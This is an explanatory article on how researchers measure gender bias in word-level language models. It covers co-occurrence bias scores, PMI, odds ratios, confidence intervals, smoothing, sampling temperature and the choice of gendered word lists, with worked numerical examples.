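# Measuring gender bias in word-level language models

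## Word-level language models and the two places to look for bias

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Phone keyboards use language models to suggest words, and speech recognisers use them to choose between phrases that sound alike. A model learns these probabilities from text people have written, so they reflect how people write about women and men. If news stories mention doctors mostly alongside *he* and *his*, a model trained on those stories will tend to do the same. Researchers studying gender bias in language models try to measure that tendency. Much of the basic work, from 2018 to 2022, used word-level language models, which choose among whole words from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

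### From context to probabilities

The input to a word-level language model is the text so far, known as the context. The output is a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, which add up to 1. This list is the next-word distribution. For the context *The doctor said that*, part of it might look like this (with invented numbers):

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| he | 0.20 |
| the | 0.15 |
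| she | 0.08 |
| it | 0.05 |
| patients | 0.02 |

The remaining 0.50 is spread over the thousands of other words in the vocabulary, most of which have a probability near zero. Here *he* has two and a half times the probability of *she*. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence.

The model learns these probabilities during training, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook. At each position in the training text, the model outputs a distribution over the next word. It then incurs a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, if the text continued with *he*, and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continued with *she*. Training adjusts the model's internal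 numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss.

For a context that occurs often, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the word frequencies in the training text. If *she* follows a context 8 times in 100, the best probability for *she* is 0.08. Learning a regularity lowers the loss whether it is in grammar or in whom journalists describe as doctors. Few long contexts occur twice, though, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and its gender associations can be weaker or stronger than those in the text.

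Most of the models in these studies are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), neural networks that read one word at a time and keep a running record of the context as a list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin describe three "gates" that control this record. A forget gate erases parts of it, an add gate writes in information from the current word, and an output gate selects what is relevant to the next prediction. This design helps the model handle words that depend on distant ones. In their example *The flights the airline was canceling were full*, the plural *were* depends on *flights*, even though the singular *airline* comes in between. Similarly, *she* early in a sentence can shift the probability of *nurse* many words later.

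These networks are small. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) described a three-layer LSTM with 1,150 units in its hidden layer, and *Fraternal Dropout* (2017) reports that it has 24 million or 34 million parameters, depending on the training text. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019) used this design for its measurements.

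The usual test of a language model is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy on text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. An average loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, the same as a model that always spreads its probability evenly over ten words, one of them correct. Merity and colleagues reached 57.3 on the Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2, two standard corpora. Bordia and Bowman got 62.56 and 67.67 on the same two, and 118.01 on a sample of newspaper articles.

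Little can be concluded from the gap between the last figure and the others, because perplexities are comparable only between models that have the same vocabulary and are tested on the same text. Conventions also differ. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), for example, excludes words outside the vocabulary from its figure of 52.1 for English. A model with a good perplexity can still be biased, because a model that faithfully reproduces the imbalances in its training text will predict similar text well.

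### The training texts and their vocabularies

Four collections of text, or corpora, recur in this work. Their sizes are in tokens, which include every occurrence of a word and any punctuation marks the corpus keeps.

| Corpus | Contents | Tokens | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | News text in lower case, without punctuation | 929,590 for training | 10,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 600 well-rated Wikipedia articles | 2,088,628 for training | 33,278 |
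| CNN/Daily Mail | 219,506 newspaper articles | About 178 million, of which studies use 1% or 5% | 208,045 before sampling |
| English Wikipedia | Sentences in shuffled order | 90 million | 50,000 |

The figures for the first two come from *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016). Merity and colleagues compiled WikiText-2 because they found the Penn Treebank too small and too heavily simplified. WikiText-2 keeps capital letters, so *He* and *he* are separate words with separate probabilities, and anyone counting gendered words has to list both.

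The name of the third corpus is misleading, because the 219,506 articles that the bias studies cite include none from CNN. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail to test reading comprehension, and 219,506 is exactly the sum of the three Daily Mail portions. The bias studies may also rest on quite different amounts of this text. Bordia and Bowman kept 1% of the sentences, while Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, kept 5% of the text, about 8.25 million tokens.

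Gulordava and colleagues assembled the Wikipedia corpus to test whether networks learn grammar, and split it eight to one between training and validation. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues later used it to track how gender bias develops during training.

Only part of a training corpus bears on gender. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found a gendered word, such as *she* or *father*, in about 7,579 of the 36,718 sentences in their WikiText-2 training text, or roughly one in five.

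A fixed vocabulary has to leave words out. WikiText-2 drops every word that occurs fewer than three times, and the Penn Treebank version keeps only the 10,000 most frequent. Both replace the other words with a single unknown-word token, which accounts for 4.8% of the tokens in the Penn Treebank and 2.6% in WikiText-2. The model treats this token as one more word to predict. *From Characters to Words to in Between* (2017) states that such a model can predict only words from its finite output vocabulary.

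A rare word therefore cannot have a score, because the output contains no number for it. In the Wikipedia corpus, van der Wal and colleagues found *nurse* 783 times and *receptionist* only 66 times. At the same rates, a text the size of WikiText-2 would contain *nurse* about eighteen times but *receptionist* only once or twice, below the cut-off of three. The actual counts depend on which articles were included, but seemingly ordinary occupations can disappear this way. The words that the placeholder replaces all share one probability, whether they are surnames, technical terms or uncommon job titles. Some gendered words are also rare enough to be replaced, so a passage about a stepmother may appear to mention no woman.

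Most current models avoid the problem by working with pieces of words, called tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, note that although they speak of words, language models usually compute probabilities over tokens in practice. Such a model might build *receptionist* from *reception* and *ist*, and the word's probability is then the product of the probabilities of the two pieces. This makes rare words measurable, but comparing a one-piece word with a three-piece word takes some extra bookkeeping.

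Word-level models are still convenient to study because a researcher can print the entire next-word distribution, count every word in the training text, and retrain the model with one thing changed. Van der Wal and colleagues chose a small LSTM for similar reasons. They trained it three times from different random starting points and saved copies along the way, with full access to the data and to the model's internal state at each save. Outsiders can seldom do this with a large commercial model.

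### Reading the probabilities and sampling the text

Researchers can look for gender bias in a trained model's word probabilities or in text sampled from them. Qian and colleagues did both. They fed the model openings such as *He is a* and recorded the probability of *doctor*, then repeated this with a female word in place of *He*. Comparing the two probabilities is the principle of the paired-sentence test. They also had each model generate 10,000 documents of 500 words and counted which words appeared near female and male words.

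A model's probabilities can be read exactly, with no sampling error, even when the probability of *she* in some context is very small. But the researcher has to choose the contexts, and a dozen sentences of the form *He is a* may be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. Generated text covers whatever the model tends to produce, and it can be compared directly with the training text because the same counting procedure works on both. However, counts from generated text are noisy. If a model produces a word once in a million tokens on average, a sample of a million tokens has a better than one-in-three chance of not containing it.

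To sample text, a program draws a word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. With the invented numbers above, a hundred draws after *The doctor said that* would produce *he* about twenty times and *she* about eight times. Bordia and Bowman started from 2,000 random seeds, continued each for up to 500 words, and generated a million tokens per model.

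The generated text resembles news writing but makes little sense. One passage from the Daily Mail model begins "she was put on her own machine to raise money for her own wedding", and the rest contains many unknown-word tokens. Part of the problem is that the context is always real text during training but the model's own earlier output during sampling, so one odd word makes another more likely. Counting the words near *crying* or *leadership* in such text still captures which words the model puts together, but the passages can hardly be treated as statements about anyone.

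Many programs also apply a setting called temperature, written τ. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) describes this as raising every probability to the power 1/τ, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which favours more likely words, and as τ approaches 0 the program always picks the most probable word. With a Penn Treebank model, Stewart got varied but shaky sentences at 1.0. At 0.5 the sentences were more grammatical but duller, and the New York Stock Exchange came up twice in three of them.

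Temperature changes the ratio between the probabilities of *he* and *she*. In the doctor example, a temperature of 0.5 squares 0.20 and 0.08 to give 0.04 and 0.0064 before rescaling, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to 6.25. At any single step, this temperature doubles the logarithm of every such ratio. Sampling at a low temperature can therefore increase the measured gender bias even when the model has not changed.

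A second distortion is that a low temperature reduces the share of an answer that is split among many alternatives. Stewart imagines a person who, asked what day it is, answers "I don't know" 30% of the time and names each of the seven days 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, the share of "I don't know" rises to 56.25%. The same happens with gendered words. If *he* has a probability of 0.20 and *she* and *mother* have 0.10 each, the male and female totals start out equal, but at 0.5 the male total is twice the female one. Bordia and Bowman avoided both distortions by drawing words in proportion to their unaltered probabilities, which is a temperature of 1. Comparing studies of generated text therefore requires knowing the temperature as well as the corpus.

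### What counts as gender bias

These studies use different formulas but share the working notion that a word that does not itself denote gender is biased if the model, or the text, ties it more strongly to one gender than to the other. Qian and colleagues call a word biased towards a gender when it occurs more often with words of that gender. Lu and colleagues frame bias causally, so that swapping *he* for *she* should ideally leave the probability of an occupation unchanged. van der Wal and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from a norm and take equal association as the norm, although other baselines, such as the training text, are possible. These definitions all treat gender as binary, which both Qian and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

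Measuring an association between a word and a gender does not settle whether the association is wrong. Qian and colleagues point out that *pregnant* is associated with gender and has no male counterpart, and few people would want a model to use it equally of women and men. Bordia and Bowman list *Katherine* among the words that lean female and *Henry* among those that lean male, as one would expect of first names. Their lists also contain *makeup* and *lawyer*, where the case for concern is easier to make, but the same calculation produced all four results. Van der Wal and colleagues say that whether a bias does harm depends on the application and on what fair behaviour would be in that application. Their example is a translation system that makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman.

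## Scoring one word by the company it keeps

The scores that Bordia and Bowman published for *makeup*, *lawyer* and other words are based on co-occurrence counts. A program records a co-occurrence each time a target word appears within a set distance of a gendered word such as *she* or *father*. Words that appear disproportionately near female words get a positive word bias score, and those that appear disproportionately near male words get a negative one. Large texts usually contain more male words than female ones, so the raw counts need adjusting before they can be compared.

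### From counts to a score

Suppose a corpus of one million words contains 10,000 female words and 20,000 male words. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The program ignores stop words, which are very common words such as *the* and *of*, and does not score the gendered words themselves. If that leaves ten neighbours to count around each gendered word, the corpus has 100,000 co-occurrences with female words and 200,000 with male words. Three target words might have these counts:

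| Word | Near female words | Near male words | Share of female total | Share of male total | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 60 | 240 | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| nurse | 90 | 45 | 0.09% | 0.0225% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Tuesday | 50 | 100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |

The program divides each count by the total for that gender. *Doctor* accounts for 60 of the 100,000 co-occurrences with female words, or 0.06%, and for 240 of the 200,000 with male words, or 0.12%. The first share divided by the second is 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, which is the score. With c(w,f) and c(w,m) for the word's two counts, and C(f) and C(m) for the two totals, the calculation is:

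score(w) = ln { [c(w,f) / C(f)] / [c(w,m) / C(m)] }

In a corpus with twice as many male words as female words, a word that has nothing to do with gender, such as *Tuesday*, appears near male words twice as often as near female words, but its score is 0.

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a word four times as common near female words scores 1.39 and one four times as common near male words scores −1.39. Taking the exponential turns a score back into a ratio. In Bordia and Bowman's Daily Mail text, *makeup* scores 1.60, so after the adjustment it is about five times as common near female words as near male ones. *Designer*, at 0.73, is about twice as common near female words. *Lawyer*, at −0.39, is about one and a half times as common near male words, and *barrister*, at −1.35, is nearly four times as common.

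Bordia and Bowman write that a positive score means a word co-occurs more often with female words than with male words. This is true of the shares but not always of the counts. If *Tuesday* had 60 co-occurrences with female words instead of 50, it would score 0.18, even though it would still have more co-occurrences with male words (100).

### An ambiguity in the published formula

The formula that Bordia and Bowman printed contains an extra division:

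P(w|g) = [c(w,g) / Σᵢ c(wᵢ,g)] / [c(g) / Σᵢ c(wᵢ)]

Here g stands for one gender and c(g) for the number of words of that gender in the text. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of P(w|f) to P(w|m). The bottom half of the formula is the base rate, which is 0.01 for female words and 0.02 for male words in the example. It is unclear from the notation whether the sum in the top half covers co-occurrences with one gender or with both.

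If the sum covers only one gender, the numerator is already the share in the table above, so dividing by the base rate corrects for the surplus of male words a second time. For *Tuesday*, this gives 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05 for female words and 0.0005 / 0.02 = 0.025 for male words. The ratio is 2, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69, even though the word has no association with gender. If the sum covers both genders, it is 300,000 in both calculations and cancels out. The ratio is then the ratio of the counts, 50/100, times the ratio of male to female words, 2/1. This equals 1, so the score is ln 1, or 0.

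| Word | Sum over one gender | Sum over both genders |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0 | −0.69 |
| nurse | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Tuesday | 0.69 | 0 |

With the one-gender sum, *doctor* looks neutral and *nurse* looks twice as strongly female as it should.

Summing over both genders makes better sense of the notation. The numerator is then the probability of the word and the gender occurring together, and the denominator is the probability of the gender, so their ratio is a conditional probability, as P(w|g) should be. The published results also fit this version. Bordia and Bowman found more male words than female ones in the Penn Treebank, where the average size of a score is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 1.00. If scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, their average size is 0.80 standard deviations. Shifting every score by 0.69 would raise that to 0.98, further from the reported 0.83. This is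 only weak evidence, because real scores may not follow a bell curve.

*decoding-biases* (Sheng, 2023), a re-implementation of the score for newer models such as GPT-2, avoids the ambiguity by leaving out the base rate and dividing each count by the gender's own total, as in the first table. A researcher can check any version of the score by randomly shuffling the words of a text and scoring the result. The scores of common words should then centre on 0.

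### How far the window reaches

Bordia and Bowman used two rules for what counts as near. Their fixed window covers the ten words before the target word and the ten after it, each with a weight of 5%. They also tried other sizes between 5 and 15. Their unlimited window has no edge, but the weights fall with distance. A gendered word next to the target has a weight of 5%, and each further step multiplies the weight by 0.95:

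weight at distance d = 0.05 × 0.95^(d−1)

At ten words the weight is about 0.032, and at fifty words about 0.004. The weights on each side add up to 1, with 40% of the total within ten words of the target and about 8% more than fifty words away. The unlimited window gives closer words more weight, but most of the total is on words that the fixed window excludes.

A short window mostly picks up words from the same phrase or sentence, such as *she* in *she is a nurse*. A long window reflects the topic of the passage, so in reports on men's football, *stadium* and *ticket* could lean male without describing anybody. If the program counted every word in the text equally, regardless of distance, each target word would co-occur with every gendered word and all scores would be 0.

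Widening the window should therefore tend to pull scores towards 0, but in two of the three corpora the reported scores moved sharply away from it. Their average size rises from 0.83 with the fixed window to 3.81 with the unlimited one in the Penn Treebank, and from 0.80 to 3.70 in WikiText-2. In the Daily Mail corpus it rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. A score of 3.81 means that a word is 45 times as common near one gender as near the other, which is hard to believe of an average word. These numbers give little support to Bordia and Bowman's claim that the falling weights make the measure more stable.

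Bordia and Bowman's slides apply the fixed window to a passage of training text about a family of doctors named Farrer. *Doctor* occurs four times, with seven male words (*he* four times, and *son*, *his* and *uncle* once each) and no female words within ten words of it. Three of the seven are in a neighbouring sentence, so a program that counted only words in the same sentence would find four.

### Pointwise mutual information and the odds ratio

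Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is an older measure of how strongly two words go together. It compares how often they co-occur with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(w,f) = ln { p(w,f) / [p(w) × p(f)] }

If *nurse* appears near female words three times as often as chance would produce, its PMI with them is ln 3, or 1.10. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, showed that subtracting a word's PMI with male words from its PMI with female words gives the logarithm of a ratio of conditional probabilities, which is the word bias score. Since p(w,f) / p(f) is the same as p(w|f), the steps are:

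PMI(w,f) − PMI(w,m) = ln [p(w|f) / p(w)] − ln [p(w|m) / p(w)] = ln [p(w|f) / p(w|m)]

The word's overall frequency, p(w), cancels out. In a 2014 copy of the English Wikipedia, *nurse* scored 1.316, so it was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

Some studies use PMI without the subtraction. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) ranked words by their PMI with *man*, *men*, *woman* and *women* in a collection of human-written sentences and in versions written by large language models. In both, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity, and the terms from the human-written sentences included *wrestling*, *poker* and *chess*. Such a list describes how a text portrays men, but a word that ranks high for *man* may also rank high for *woman*, so only a comparison of the two can show which gender the word is more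 strongly associated with.

The counts for *doctor* can also go into a two-by-two table:

| | doctor | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near female words | 60 | 99,940 | 100,000 |
| Near male words | 240 | 199,760 | 200,000 |

The odds of *doctor* are 60 to 99,940 near female words and 240 to 199,760 near male words. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.4997. Its logarithm, −0.6937, is almost the same as the word bias score, −0.6931, because *doctor* makes up such a small part of each row. Valentini and colleagues used this approximation because the uncertainty of an odds ratio has a standard formula.

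### Confidence intervals for single words

Another sample of text from the same source might have had 52 or 67 co-occurrences of *doctor* with female words instead of 60. If co-occurrences happen independently, a count of n typically varies by about √n. A small change in n changes ln n by that amount divided by n, so ln n varies by about √n / n, or 1/√n, and its variance is 1/n. The logarithm of the odds ratio is a sum and difference of the logarithms of the four counts, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The standard error is the square root of their total:

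SE = √(1/60 + 1/240 + 1/99,940 + 1/199,760) ≈ √(1/60 + 1/240) ≈ 0.14

The last two terms are small enough to ignore, so the uncertainty depends on the word's own two counts, and mostly on the smaller one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here it is for the two frequent words and for a rare one, *receptionist*:

| Word | Near female words | Near male words | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
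|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 60 | 240 | −0.69 | 0.14 | −0.98 to −0.41 |
| nurse | 90 | 45 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 1.03 to 1.74 |
| receptionist | 2 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.22 | −1.01 to 3.79 |

*Nurse* and *receptionist* have the same score, but the evidence is much stronger for *nurse*, which is between 2.8 and 5.7 times as common near female words as near male ones. For *receptionist* the range is from about 0.4 to 44 times, so the word might even lean male. *Receptionist* has so few co-occurrences that even this range is only a rough guide.

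In this corpus, a word that is one and a half times as common near male words as near female words needs about 125 co-occurrences before the interval around its bias score excludes 0.

Bordia and Bowman's tables give scores without counts or intervals, but ties among the scores suggest that many of the counts were small. In the Daily Mail training text, *appealing*, *designers*, *dollar* and *fragile* all score exactly 0.44. *Encouragement*, *endure* and *thanksgiving* all score 0.85, which is ln 1.5 higher, and *journalists*, *leadership* and *outstanding* all score −0.25, which is ln 2 lower than 0.44. Small counts would produce these ties if the female-to-male ratios were 1:1, 3:2 and 1:2. The −1.35 for *barrister* would then correspond to a ratio of 1:6. If the counts were one and six, the interval would run from −3.47 to 0.77, which is too wide to show whether *barrister* leans female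 or male.

A word may be biased even if its interval is wide and includes 0. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), a revised version of the paper by Valentini and colleagues, reports a statistically significant score for *nurture* in Wikipedia but not for the rarer *nourish*. They could not tell whether *nourish* had no bias or too little data. They advise pooling the counts of synonyms and of different forms of the same word.

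The formula tends to understate the uncertainty because co-occurrences cluster. All seven male words near *doctor* in the Farrer passage come from one family's story, but the formula counts them as seven independent pieces of evidence. Resampling whole articles and recalculating the score each time would give a more realistic interval. The formula also assumes whole-number counts, so it does not apply directly to the falling weights of the unlimited window.

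Scoring a whole vocabulary also makes some words look biased by chance. Among 10,000 words with no association with gender, about 500 would have a 95% interval that excludes 0. Valentini and colleagues therefore adjusted their significance tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the words a study reports as biased.

### Zero counts and smoothing

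A word that never appears near a female word has a ratio of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. *Doctor* would get this score if the Farrer passage were the only text counted. For a word that never appears near a male word, the calculation requires dividing by 0. Keeping such words makes any average infinite, but leaving them out removes some of the most one-sided words along with some of the rarest.

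The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small number, α, to every count. Bordia and Bowman's poster lists smoothing as future work. Sheng set α to 0.01. The choice can matter more than the data. Suppose the invented corpus has 20,000 different target words, and one of them, *florist*, appears five times near female words and never near male ones:

| α | Smoothed counts for *florist* | Score |
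|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.01 and 0.01 | 6.91 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 and 0.5 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 6 and 1 | 2.40 |

With an α of 0.01, a word that co-occurs once with a female word and never with a male word would score 5.31, far above the 1.60 for *makeup*. A very small α removes the infinities but still gives rare words the most extreme scores.

Using the same α for both genders also skews the scores. In the invented corpus, a word that never appears near a gendered word would score 0.69 with an α of 0.01, a female bias based on no data. The score is above 0 because α is a larger share of the smaller female total. Adding twice as much to the male count, in line with the base rate, brings that word's score back to 0.

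*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) used a more elaborate form of smoothing to compare how often pronouns and occupations appear together in two training texts for BERT, an earlier language model from Google. It calculated a log odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds imaginary observations to the real ones. The imaginary observations dominate the result when a pair of words is rare, but their effect fades to almost nothing as the pair becomes more common.

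Other researchers set a minimum count. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applied Bordia and Bowman's score to German text from large language models, but only to words that occurred at least twice. It also stripped the gendered endings from nouns, since a German job title often marks the holder's sex. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* required at least three co-occurrences. These thresholds are low. *Receptionist*, in the example above, has exactly three co-occurrences, and its interval runs from a moderate male bias to a very large female one.

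### Whether a word's frequency changes its score

Many studies of gender bias in text use word embeddings instead of counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns embeddings from text so that words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. A target word's score is its average similarity to a set of female words minus its average similarity to a set of male words.

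The results depend partly on how common the target word is. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) tested two widely used kinds of embedding, GloVe and skip-gram. With ready-made GloVe embeddings, about the 3,000 most frequent words tended to lean male, and rarer words leaned female. With skip-gram, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male. To check whether common words really have stronger associations with men, the researchers also shuffled the words of the English Wikipedia at random. This kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so no real associations remained.

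The embeddings still produced a male bias that grew with word frequency. For words that occur more than about 10,000 times, the average score was far from 0 compared with the spread of the scores. GloVe also still gave rare words a female bias on average. The researchers suggest that the embeddings reflect the difference in frequency between the gendered words themselves. In this Wikipedia text, the eight male words on their list occur 24.8 million times in total and the eight female words 8.4 million times. That imbalance is a bias in the text, but it doesn't show whether *doctor* or *nurse* leans male.

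The count-based score showed no clear dependence on word frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, as expected, since p(w) cancels out. It leaned slightly male at every frequency. The logarithm may explain some of this lean among rare words, because chance variation lowers the average logarithm of a small count more than that of a large one, and the female counts are usually smaller. This effect is negligible for common words, so it cannot fully explain the lean.

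Frequency still affects how reliable the count-based score is. Valentini and colleagues found that scores in the original text varied more widely among rarer words. A list of the most extreme scores will therefore contain many rare words, even if rare words are no more gendered than common ones.

Count-based scores match outside data about as well as embedding-based scores do. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares the scores of occupations in Wikipedia with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. The correlation was 0.69 for the count-based score and 0.70 for each kind of embedding. Giving less weight to occupations with uncertain scores raised the count-based correlation to 0.79. In film and television subtitles, skip-gram did better, with an unweighted correlation of 0.79 against 0.66 for counting.

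Significance is harder to test with embeddings. The common method reshuffles the female and male word lists many times and checks how often a random split produces a score as large as the real one. In the 2021 version of their study, Valentini and colleagues found that this test identified only two occupations as significantly biased, while the odds ratio test identified most occupations. The reshuffling test has little power with only eight words in each list. It also measures a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much the score depends on the particular gendered words in the lists.

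### What the counts leave out

The program counts co-occurrences regardless of what the sentences mean. *She is a doctor* and *she is not a doctor* both add one co-occurrence of *doctor* with a female word. A text that repeatedly denied that women could be doctors would push the score of *doctor* towards female.

The counts also don't show whom a word describes. In the passage on Bordia and Bowman's slides, the doctor "met joan an operating theatre nurse and they were married". The nurse is a woman, but the only gendered word within ten words of *nurse* is *he*, so the sentence counts as evidence that *nurse* goes with men. Likewise, *son* is near *doctor* because the passage mentions the doctor's son. These mistakes don't necessarily average out, because in stories about married couples, a woman's job will often appear close to words for her husband.

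Count-based scores also miss associations that run through a third word. If *nurse* often appears near *ward*, and *ward* often appears near *she*, a reader or a language model may connect *nurse* with women, but the count for *nurse* rises only when a female word is within the window. Embeddings can capture these indirect links, which helps when data are scarce but makes the result harder to explain. In the subtitles, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* found that *evil* leaned male by counting and female by embeddings, but could not trace the female score to any particular source. A researcher can look up every passage that contributed to a count-based score.

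## Choosing the words that stand for women and men

The word bias score depends on which words a researcher puts on the female and male lists. The lists also determine which words are targets, because studies that score a whole vocabulary treat every word outside the lists as neutral. Published lists range from 15 to 223 pairs, and some words are treated as gendered in one study and neutral in another.

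### Three sets of lists

| Study | Gendered words | Target words |
|---|---|---|
| Bordia and Bowman | 15 pairs for the Penn Treebank, 28 for the Daily Mail, about 43 for WikiText-2 | Every other word except stop words |
| Lu and colleagues | About 120 hand-picked pairs | 64 hand-picked occupations, 59 of them single words |
| Qian and colleagues | 223 pairs from a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues | Every other word found more than 20 times near gendered words; occupations for the paired-sentence tests |

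Bordia and Bowman kept a pair only if both words occurred in the training text, so their lists differ between corpora. The WikiText-2 list is the longest, partly because it has to list *He* and *he* separately. It is the only one with *Mr.* and *Mrs.*, but it lacks *brother* and *sister*, which are in the other two. None of the three includes *himself* or *herself*.

These differences matter less than one might expect for a score based on counts, because each gendered word contributes in proportion to its frequency. The pronouns largely determine the score, and adding *stepmother* changes it very little. However, a common word that doesn't belong on the list can seriously distort it. Rare words matter more in measures that average over pairs, such as Qian and colleagues' paired-sentence tests, because an obscure pair has the same weight as *he* and *she*.

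### Words that do not pair off neatly

*Her* corresponds to *him* in *I saw her* and to *his* in *her car*. When Lu and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a training text, they used part-of-speech tags to choose between *him* and *his*. The same ambiguity affects comparisons of probabilities. After *The nurse called*, *her* could be an object (*called her*) or a possessive (*called her brother*). In an invented example, a model gives *her* a probability of 0.12, *his* 0.10 and *him* 0.02. *Her* is 1.2 times as likely as *his* and six times as likely as *him*, which looks like a female bias, but the two male words together have the same probability as *her*.

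In the appendix to Bordia and Bowman's paper, *wife* is on the male list and *husband* is on the female list for all three corpora. This is presumably a mistake, since *husbands* and *wives* are on the correct lists where they appear. If the program used these lists for counting, then in *his wife, a nurse*, it would count both *his* and *wife* as male words near *nurse*.

The swap may not have affected the counts. The appendix presents the lists as "defining sets", which Bordia and Bowman used to find the direction in the model's embeddings that separates female words from male ones. They started from the difference between the two words in each pair, and reversing a difference leaves it on the same line, so the swap does no harm there. The paper also gives *wife* its own score in WikiText-2, which a word on either counting list should not have.

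That score is −0.92, which means *wife* is about 2.5 times as common near male words as near female ones. The likely reason is the phrase *his wife*, which puts a word for a woman next to a male word.

Other pairs match a female word with one that can refer to anyone. Lu and colleagues' list pairs *manageress* with *manager*, *matron* with *governor* and *governesses* with *tutors*. Putting *manager* on the male list makes words that often appear near it, such as *sales* or *club*, look male by definition. Bordia and Bowman instead treated *manager* as a target word, measuring its bias rather than using it to measure the bias of other words. In WikiText-2 it scored −1.58, which means it was nearly five times as common near male words as near female ones.

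Some pairs also cause errors because one of the words has a second meaning. Lu and colleagues' list includes *sire* and *dam*, for the parents of an animal, and *daddies* and *mummies*. A program that swaps these words in both directions would replace *dam* with *sire* in a sentence about a river, and *mummies* with *daddies* in a sentence about Egyptian tombs.

A list of word pairs also leaves out gendered words that have no counterpart, such as *pregnant*. These words are then counted among the supposedly neutral target words, a limitation that Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

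### Names and titles among the target words

Bordia and Bowman's target words include first names and several words that denote only men:

| Word | Corpus | Score in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Katherine | WikiText-2 | 1.78 |
| Peter | WikiText-2 | −0.69 |
| Edward | WikiText-2 | −0.68 |
| Henry | WikiText-2 | −0.59 |
| George | WikiText-2 | −0.52 |
| Stephen | WikiText-2 | −0.35 |
| Sir | WikiText-2 | −0.01 |
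| businessman | Daily Mail | −0.19 |

Such words might inflate the average. If 900 ordinary words had an average absolute score of 0.5 and 100 names averaged 1.5, including the names would raise the overall average from 0.5 to 0.6. A corpus full of biographies could then look more biased than one without them, even if both described doctors and nurses in the same way.

The published scores don't support this. The seven WikiText-2 words in the table average 0.66, below the whole-corpus average of 0.80, and only *Katherine* scores above the corpus average. Seven words from a table of selected examples can't settle the question, but they show that names can lower the average as well as raise it. Rare words, whose scores are noisy and often extreme, may partly explain the high corpus average.

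Names cause a clearer problem when researchers try to reduce bias. In text from Bordia and Bowman's ordinary WikiText-2 model, *Katherine* had a bias score of 2.27. After they trained the model with a penalty on gender information in its embeddings, the score fell as low as 0.69. This drop counts as progress in the average score, although few readers would object to a model that refers to Katherine as *she*.

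Words that are gendered by definition can still be useful for checking the scores. In the Daily Mail, *businessman* scored −0.19 and *lawyer* −0.39, even though a businessman is always a man and a lawyer need not be. The size of a score is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a word implies a gender.

A short list of occupations avoids most of these problems but leaves out words such as *crying* and *leadership*. The list still needs checking, because Lu and colleagues' occupations include the gendered word *fisherman*.

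### How much the list changes the result

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists, or "seed sets", from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research. In one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list, and in several they could not tell which list went with which experiment.

One study tested whether the choice of words matters by training word embeddings on two collections of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. It then measured how close female words were to a set of unpleasant words, such as *filth* and *murder*, using six lists of female words from earlier papers. All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied widely. The two genres looked alike with some lists and quite different with others, so the choice of list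 could change a researcher's conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively.

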